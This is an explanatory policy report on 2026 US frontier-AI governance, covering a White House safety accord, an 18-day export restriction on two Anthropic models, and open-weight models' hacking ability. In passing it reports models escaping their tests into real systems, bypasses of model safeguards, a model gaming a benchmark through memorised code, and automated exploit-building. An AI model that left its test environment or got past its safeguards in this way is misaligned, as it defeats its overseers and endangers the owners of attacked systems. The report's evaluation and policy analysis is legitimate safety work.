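On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell access to frontier models, were not among them.

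According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord describes four layers of control over frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
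- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of these people.

The first layer has two provisions on cyber security. Companies should monitor their models for cyber risks, as well as biological and chemical ones, and should make sure that the models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", in Mascellino's paraphrase. The second provision follows several incidents in which models left their tests and entered real systems. It covers attacks that nobody intended, which section 3 does not. The NSA's benchmark in that section measures what a model could do for whoever controls it. A criminal who uses a model to rob a hospital intends the intrusion, so that case falls under the more general promise to monitor cyber risks. In Mascellino's account, the accord sets no level of hacking ability at which a company must restrict a model or contact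 the government.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | set up a team of its own to check on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | engage an outside auditor |
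| 31 December 2026 | announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "aim" to convene the independent board committee |

The auditors will arrive up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and Stan points out that the audits themselves have no deadline. Each company will also write its own standards. According to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", but two companies could adopt very different tests for this and both meet the January deadline.

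### What happens to a company that declines

Neither document includes a penalty. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

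Industry executives told the Journal that refusing a test would still be risky for a company, particularly if somebody raised safety concerns after the release. The company would then have to explain to customers, courts and Congress why it had turned down a free examination by the NSA.

The government also has powers that do not depend on the order. The licensing clause limits only what section 3 authorises, not export control law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used that law against two Anthropic models. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later, and its staff probably saw the connection. The Pentagon had separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about military use, not testing, which showed that a company on bad terms with the administration could also lose government business.

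Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, goes somewhat too far in calling the result a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted by Nolan). A licensing authority can forbid a sale, has to apply a published standard, and usually has to give reasons that a court can review, whereas here a company can legally release its model whatever the NSA thinks. But Thierer is right that informal pressure can be more arbitrary than a licence, because an applicant for a licence at least knows what to submit and where to appeal. Testing is legally voluntary, but the three companies with the strongest models probably have little choice in practice.

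### Speed, secrecy and the smaller labs

The administration wants the security benefits of testing without slowing American companies down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and keep the country's lead in AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing of the industry accord, praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The review of GPT-5.6 supports the claim that this kind of testing can be fast.

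There is also a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Once test questions become public, they end up in training data and the scores become much less informative, as OpenAI suspected of Astra's result on ExploitBench. A published threshold would also tempt developers to present a model as just below it, and foreign intelligence services might learn from it which kinds of attack worry the NSA most.

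None of this is a reason to hide the framework. Publishing a confidentiality clause would not help a developer train a model to cheat on the tests, and foreign spies would learn little from the name of the contact office. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that the administration did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. That is true, but it does not explain why the framework should be withheld.

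Smaller labs bear most of the burden. Nolan writes that they worry a process they cannot see will strengthen closed, "government-approved" models. The exemption for open models spares them the delay, but customers may prefer a model that the NSA has examined, and companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit one voluntarily. Stan (2026) makes the competitive point in the title *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The advantage is probably small today, because few small labs have a model near the frontier. It would grow if one of them caught up and had to learn the procedure from its competitors.

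The complaint about secrecy has support across party lines. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. The letter is available as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favours stronger federal rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work publicly. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would get early access.

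Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare, has argued for measuring what models can do before setting rules for them. A government that knows what a model can do is less likely to choose a rule that is too strict or too weak. Section 3 partly follows this approach, because the benchmark comes before any power to restrict. But measurement improves public policy only if enough people can see the results. Britain's AI Security Institute has published how often Mythos Preview and the Astra models completed its simulated attacks, without giving away the solutions. The NSA could do something similar. Its threshold affects which models enter the review, so companies have more reason to game its tests than the British ones, but a summary published months later would help them little. Congress could then judge whether a voluntary system was enough.

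### The example scanner's maker

The firm behind the example scanner builds on a hosted model and does not train its own, so it has nothing to submit and no obligations under Section 3. The company that hosts the model would deal with the NSA. The firm would mostly notice that new models arrived later, on a date that neither company fully controlled.

The firm might try to become a trusted partner. The order says that early access should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure, and a product that protects hospitals fits those aims. But this customer is a European hospital group, and the criteria for choosing partners are secret. CISA must also help American operators, such as rural hospitals, get cyber security tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". That may help the firm's sales at home, but it does not help the European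 group.

A larger gap is that the benchmark evaluates models, while the scanner is a model plus a scaffold. A good scaffold can make a model much better at finding and exploiting flaws. The NSA may well use scaffolds in its tests, but it can't anticipate every product people will later build. If the scanner made a model just below the threshold as capable as a covered one, nothing in section 3 would prompt a new review of the model or the scanner.

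The position changes if the firm downloads an open-weight model, trains it to write exploits and keeps the new weights private, because it has then arguably developed a closed model. Whether that model counts as "state-of-the-art" depends on a definition the firm has never seen. People who have seen the definition could not explain it clearly to reporters.

The accord may affect the scanner sooner. Its signatories have promised controls against models that access systems in unintended ways, and the scanner sends thousands of probes to other people's machines every day. To the host, an authorised test of a hospital can look much like an agent accessing systems it wasn't meant to. The firm should probably expect more questions from its host after January, and it would help to have the hospital group's signed permission ready.

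## The 18-day US export restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaims any licensing of AI models, but the department relied on export law, which the order had not changed. The department withdrew the restriction after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

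Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, three days before the restriction. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing members. The government imposed the restriction after hearing of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

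### Three letters

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the first letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he gave no specific details of the danger, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) points out.

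A "foreign person" in these rules is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any foreign company or government. A Canadian on a work visa in Seattle is a foreign person, for example, as were some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, since a billing address doesn't show it. It could have kept the models running for customers it believed to be American, but any mistake might have led to a penalty. Its older models stayed available because the letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

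Anthropic's staff then met officials almost every day. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restriction. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models could do the same things and what it would take for Commerce to restore access, and they wanted answers by 26 June.

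On that day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, exempting more than 100 American institutions, named in an annex, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. An Indian engineer at one of the named American companies could therefore use Mythos 5, but a British company could not. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* adds that the remaining requirements stayed in force "until further notice". So for four days selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the safer public version stayed off. This made some sense because officials knew who the selected organisations were.

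A third letter, on 30 June, ended the restriction. Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) has the full statement), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

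- look for security risks in the models and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its misuse reports, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also added a filter against the reported bypass, but the filter blocks harmless coding requests more often.

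Lutnick reserved the right in writing to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Trump's June order lets developers choose whether to show the government a model before release, but Anthropic has now promised to do so and could face the licence requirement again if it breaks that promise. Much of what it promised was work it was already doing.

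### How an export rule can apply to one company

An exporter normally works out whether it needs a licence by looking up its product on a published list, such as the one for intrusion software. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bypass the list by sending a company an "is-informed" letter that requires a licence for named exports. The requirement applies immediately, without a public draft, and doesn't bind competitors with similar products. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

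Anthropic did not ship a physical product to its customers, so the letter also relied on the deemed-export rule. This rule treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

The table compares the two legal provisions Lutnick cited, using the texts in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* and the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

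| | Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations | Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power | BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" | The Commerce Secretary sets controls, including interim ones, such as telling a company that it needs a licence |
| What it covers | Any item subject to the export regulations | Emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security |
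| What must come first | An "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or an embargoed country | A process across several agencies that identifies the technology and includes public comment |
| Licence applications | BIS presumes that it will refuse | The Secretary considers any threat to national security that the intelligence director reports |

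The military intelligence rule is narrow. It covers the GRU for Russia and the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department for China. Civilian spy agencies fall under another section, and the rule does not mention criminals. It does cover these military services "wherever located", which helps Commerce because an officer working through a rented server in Frankfurt looks like a German customer. Even so, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in every country. Restricting every export to every foreigner also stretches the meaning of "specific exports".

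### Is a model a controlled item?

Before June 2026, export lawyers thought of an AI model mainly as a file. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a model's weights (its trained parameters) are the easiest part to treat as a technology, because anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list for the first time. The entry, numbered 4E091, used the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order on safety tests, 10^26 training operations. The framework also divided countries into three tiers, with the best terms for 18 close allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the Trump administration's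 policy as non-enforcement, but nobody had to comply in either case.

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the administration was declining to enforce those controls while imposing new ones on Anthropic. Unlike the letter, the old rule had a published threshold and treated allies better than rivals.

A control on weights would have had little effect on Fable 5's customers, because a hosted model's weights stay on the servers when people use it. It would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem. Lutnick instead named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown thinks the department had never done before.

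The export regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not name any item that required Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly referred to something else.

Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer from a model could still count as technology if it contained the information someone needed to develop or use a controlled product, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory is more plausible, but it covers very few answers.

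Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter did not name particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. A German student who asked Fable 5 to check an essay received no such help.

### Does using a model export it?

BIS has considered remote use of software before and took a relaxed view each time. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised a company that supplying computing capacity over the internet was a service outside the export regulations. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, a 2011 opinion concluded that letting foreign technicians maintain a cloud provider's servers does not export the customers' data to them, although giving them other controlled technology still might. Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) extended the reasoning to online shops whose customers run a program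 in the cloud without downloading it.

All three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In its 2022 guidance on hacking tools, the bureau similarly told firms that running a testing tool from an American server is not an export.

The Harvard Law Review essay also cites the regulations in support of this view. In 2016 BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not amount to releasing it, because the person has not learned anything about how it works. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

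Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal a good deal in bulk. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Distillation is a real form of leakage, but it takes organised querying on a large scale, so it might justify a limit on bulk use or a licence for certain customers and is a poor reason to cut off a single Canadian employee.

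In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the pending bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. But one chamber's vote is fairly weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. The bureau's own opinions weaken its case more, because companies relied on them for more than a decade to build their businesses.

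### Kessler's testimony and the missing process

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the same procedure (S&P Global, 2026).

His answer works for section 744.22(b), which does not mention other agencies, but much less well for section 4817. Section 4817 lets Commerce control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires both an interagency process and public comment. The power to impose interim controls lets Commerce act before it has written a full regulation, but the text does not obviously let it skip the identification. Commerce did ask for comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI,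 but it would have to interpret that request very broadly to cover two models released in June 2026. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter, but Kessler would not confirm it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks, a job he assigned to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Another member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer suggests that the threat of restrictions like those in the June letters gives companies a reason to cooperate with the voluntary scheme in the June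 order.

### The Legion LegalTech case

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225), asking a judge to vacate the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

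Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that American sanctions law protects. The essay in Harvard Law Review says the export regulations lack this protection. But section 4817 forbids the Secretary to use that section against technology described in the part of the sanctions statute that contains the protection. If a court accepted that a model's answers resemble a book, one of Lutnick's two legal grounds would be in doubt.

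No court appears to have ruled on Legion's suit as of early December 2026. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and courts rarely decide whether an order was lawful once it is no longer in force. Legion could argue that the court should still rule because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the order. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the statute that people usually use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore has to show that Commerce had no power to issue the order, which is harder than showing that it used its power badly.

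### Security or leverage

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a partner that both sides trusted showed officials the bypass, the officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Semafor reported that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

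The fear behind the restriction was reasonable, because Chinese state-sponsored spies had used Claude for a hacking campaign in 2025, only nine months earlier, and Mythos 5 was much better at hacking. But nationality is a bad way to find such people. Those spies lied about who they were, and an American criminal could have used the same bypass without exporting anything. The concern about the South Korean partner fits the military intelligence rule far better, and a letter about that one customer would have dealt with it.

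Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. It says weaker public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. It also says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the place where the department assesses models. The government does not seem to have published an assessment that would settle the dispute. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release beforehand.

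Critics suspect another motive. EFF argues that the administration has repeatedly singled out one company while otherwise avoiding rules for AI. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind those measures "slim". But an appeals court upheld a parallel designation that September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

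The evidence that the restriction was politically motivated is suggestive but circumstantial. Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks, and it lifted Anthropic's restriction after 18 days. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused a request, that would explain why the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution when it had only made a request of OpenAI.

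A government acting in good faith has good reason to avoid private letters without published criteria, because they make the suspicion almost impossible to disprove. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard process with proportionate remedies. Commerce could also have taken an option that Mayer Brown suggests and published a temporary entry on its control list that described the worrying capability and applied to every developer.

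### Allies without access

The restriction made no exception for allies at first, and the exemption of 26 June went to American institutions. After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still consulting the government about which international Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, thinks the decision hurt the cyber defenders it was supposed to protect.

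Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. Customers' plans for a failed supplier did not help, because the supplier had not failed and was not allowed to fix the problem. The two argue that if frontier models become important to defending hospitals and power grids, countries that rely on American models will also depend on the decisions of American officials. France's president warned that European governments could not build on something that might be switched off overnight.

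Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. A frontier model would be harder to copy than GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that keeping up with the best models costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power. They therefore advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with neighbours and control where and how models run, instead of trying to train a rival to Claude.

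Their argument is stronger for future interruptions than for the one in June. As they acknowledge, most intrusions still succeed through basic security failings, which can be fixed without Mythos 5. Other capable models stayed available throughout, and nobody seems to have traced a successful attack to the 18-day restriction. But a government planning its defences for the next decade has to consider a longer interruption, perhaps during an unrelated dispute with Washington.

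### The example scanner's European customer

The hospital group has no contract with Anthropic, but the letter could still have stopped its scanner. Suppose the American firm was a Glasswing member and had built the scanner on Mythos 5. From the evening of 12 June, ordinary software could still have listed the hospital's open ports, but no model would have chosen the next test or written the exploit unless the firm moved the scanner to an older model and accepted worse results.

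An application for a licence would probably have failed, because BIS presumes denial when it reviews applications under the military intelligence rule. The letter covered a European hospital like any other foreign person, although under the rules for intrusion software such a hospital is a favoured buyer and usually needs no licence.

The exemption of 26 June might have helped if the firm's name was in the annex. Its own staff, including foreigners, could then have run the scanner and sent the hospital a report. If the hospital's staff had directed the agent themselves, foreign persons would have had access to the model, and that access still required a licence. Even the report could cause difficulty if BIS adopted Rozenshtein's theory about individual answers, because the report may explain how the exploit works. The intrusion-software rules exempt such explanations when they go to the people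 who repair the system, but nobody has reported a similar exemption in Lutnick's letter.

Commerce could also write directly to the company that makes the scanner. Mayer Brown warns that cloud tools for finding vulnerabilities could face the same treatment if BIS extends its reasoning. The scanner's maker could then no longer rely on the 2022 guidance that a tool on an American server stays in America.

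The hospital group should ask the firm to show that the scanner works on a second model, and to agree in the contract who pays if the scanner has to switch models. A second American model would protect the group against a letter to one developer, but not against a rule that covered all American developers.

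## Open-weight models and the limits of restricting access

The hospital group could protect itself from another letter like Lutnick's by asking for a scanner that runs on an open-weight model. Once the firm had downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor a government could switch the model off remotely, and the same would be true if a criminal downloaded them. Project Glasswing, the framework for testing models and the export restriction all dealt with closed models, so their value depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

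### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model together and on 23 July placed it well behind the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One part of the test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The previous strongest open model, GLM-5.2 from another Chinese company, Z.ai, scored 24 per cent. The last step is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. Kimi K3 did not get that far on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did on an average of 20.

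The other part was the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had done so six or seven times. An attacker might accept nine failures for one success, though on a defended network the failures could raise an alarm.

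The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare capability, but ordinary customers can't get the models in that state. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker therefore chooses between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that rarely does, so the practical gap is smaller than the gap in scores. The scores are also fairly rough, since the testers could run only a few of their tests on Kimi K3.

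### A lead of about half a year

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

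Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either of two Claude models. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the cost of one with Claude.

AISI did not assume that developers of open-weight models would soon match the sudden improvement Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April, but Z.ai came close within five months. In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

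Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after its initial training on text. The technology news site KrASIA reported that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, though both models have the same base model. An open model can therefore become more dangerous after its release. Another company with enough skill and computing power could have trained the published GLM-5.2 further in much the same way.

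Outside testers confirmed most of the improvement. The table draws on 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) and Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (October 2026).

| Tester | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52 per cent on ExploitBench, with code execution on 7 of 41 flaws | Claude Opus 4.8: 33 per cent; GLM-5.2: 21 per cent |
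| Irregular, a security company | Completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once | Irregular's best result for an open model |
| Epoch AI | 160 on a combined index of cyber tests | Mythos Preview: 165; Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: 171 |

The Japanese institute tested V8 on its own, without a real browser's sandbox, so its result doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 could take over a computer running Chrome. As with Astra's ExploitBench score, some of the answers may also have been in the model's training data.

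Anthropic was less cautious in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, where Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In June the company had expected that to take another 6 to 12 months. Its researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended restricted release, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But the Japanese institute and Epoch AI don't sell models, and their results are consistent with Anthropic's. The exact bypass rate matters little, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

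Epoch estimates that the best open model is six to seven months behind the best closed models. Restricting access to a closed model can therefore give defenders a head start of about half a year with each new capability.

Attackers can use a software maker's published fix to find the flaw and build an exploit for machines that don't have the fix yet. Epoch tested this offline with GLM-5.3. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model built exploits for six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each. It made web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

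This is awkward for Project Glasswing, whose members have been publishing fixes at about twice the earlier rate. People with an open model can study each fix for clues to the flaw it repairs. Mosk found no increase in the number of flaws attackers exploited in members' software, but his data end in October, only a few weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

### Recognising a flaw, finding one and exploiting one

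Some researchers doubt that closed models ever had much of a lead. The security company AISLE gave eight models the code containing a known flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it. In June, two companies found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Semgrep tested it on finding vulnerabilities, and Graphistry tested it on investigating security incidents.

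These results and the government tests measure different skills, so they don't contradict each other. In AISLE's test, someone had already picked out the right code. Suppose a program has 50,000 functions and one is flawed. A model that always recognises the flaw, but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound functions, would get a perfect score on a test that uses only the flawed function. It would report about 1,000 false alarms along with the real flaw if it checked the whole program.

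A model's ability to find flaws unaided is harder to test fairly, because models are trained on so much public code. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source programs. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that has memorised the original version can detect what was changed, but this would not help it find flaws in private software, such as a hospital's booking system.

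To exploit a flaw, a model must write code that works when testers run it, and GLM-5.2 was far worse at this than at finding flaws. It matched the leading models at finding flaws in Semgrep's test, but it did not reach the top level of exploitation on any of the 41 flaws in the Japanese institute's test. Z.ai has acknowledged that even GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

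In the example scanner, an open model could therefore replace a closed one in stage 3 sooner than in stage 4. Defenders can do a lot with stage 3 alone, because a software maker can often fix a flaw without seeing a finished exploit, but an attacker needs the exploit. Open models probably helped defenders more than attackers while they were good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, but the Firefox experiment suggests that this period is ending.

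### What the scaffold contributes

A good scaffold can make up for a weak model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which can run on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many. The pipeline also had handcrafted parts: rules that flag suspicious patterns in code, a collection of prepared exploits, and a check that runs the program and detects memory errors.

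The researchers tried the pipeline on a program with nine planted flaws, and it found all nine. Then they removed the handcrafted parts and left the model to work alone. The model found none of the flaws when it had to make the program crash, and two when it only had to cite the right line of source code.

The experiment supports the paper's main point that people often credit a model with what the whole system did. It is much weaker evidence that tiny models are dangerous, because most of the expertise came from the rules and prepared exploits, and human testers have long had similar tools.

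AgentFlow, a project the paper cites, is more worrying. Its researchers wrote a program that repeatedly redesigned the scaffold around an open-weight model. The resulting system found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed them all. Two were critical and let an attacker escape the sandbox. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days. If each processor rents for $2 an hour, the search would cost about $65,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford.

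A badly configured scaffold can also make a model look less capable than it is. When the Japanese institute first tested GLM-5.3, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, worse than its predecessor. The testers found in the logs that on 32 of the 41 tasks it had never called the tool that graded its work. They changed three settings that controlled how the scaffold handled the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. An attacker who has downloaded a model can keep adjusting the settings indefinitely.

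Riegler and colleagues also doubt the usual way of counting how often attackers bypass a model's safeguards. They made 225 automated attempts to get harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. An AI judge counted 40 per cent as successes, but when one author read those answers, none contained anything an attacker could use. For GPT-4o, the same author found usable content in 46 per cent of attempts. The exact figures are uncertain because only one person read the answers, but three automated graders also found GPT-4o's answers much more harmful than Claude's.

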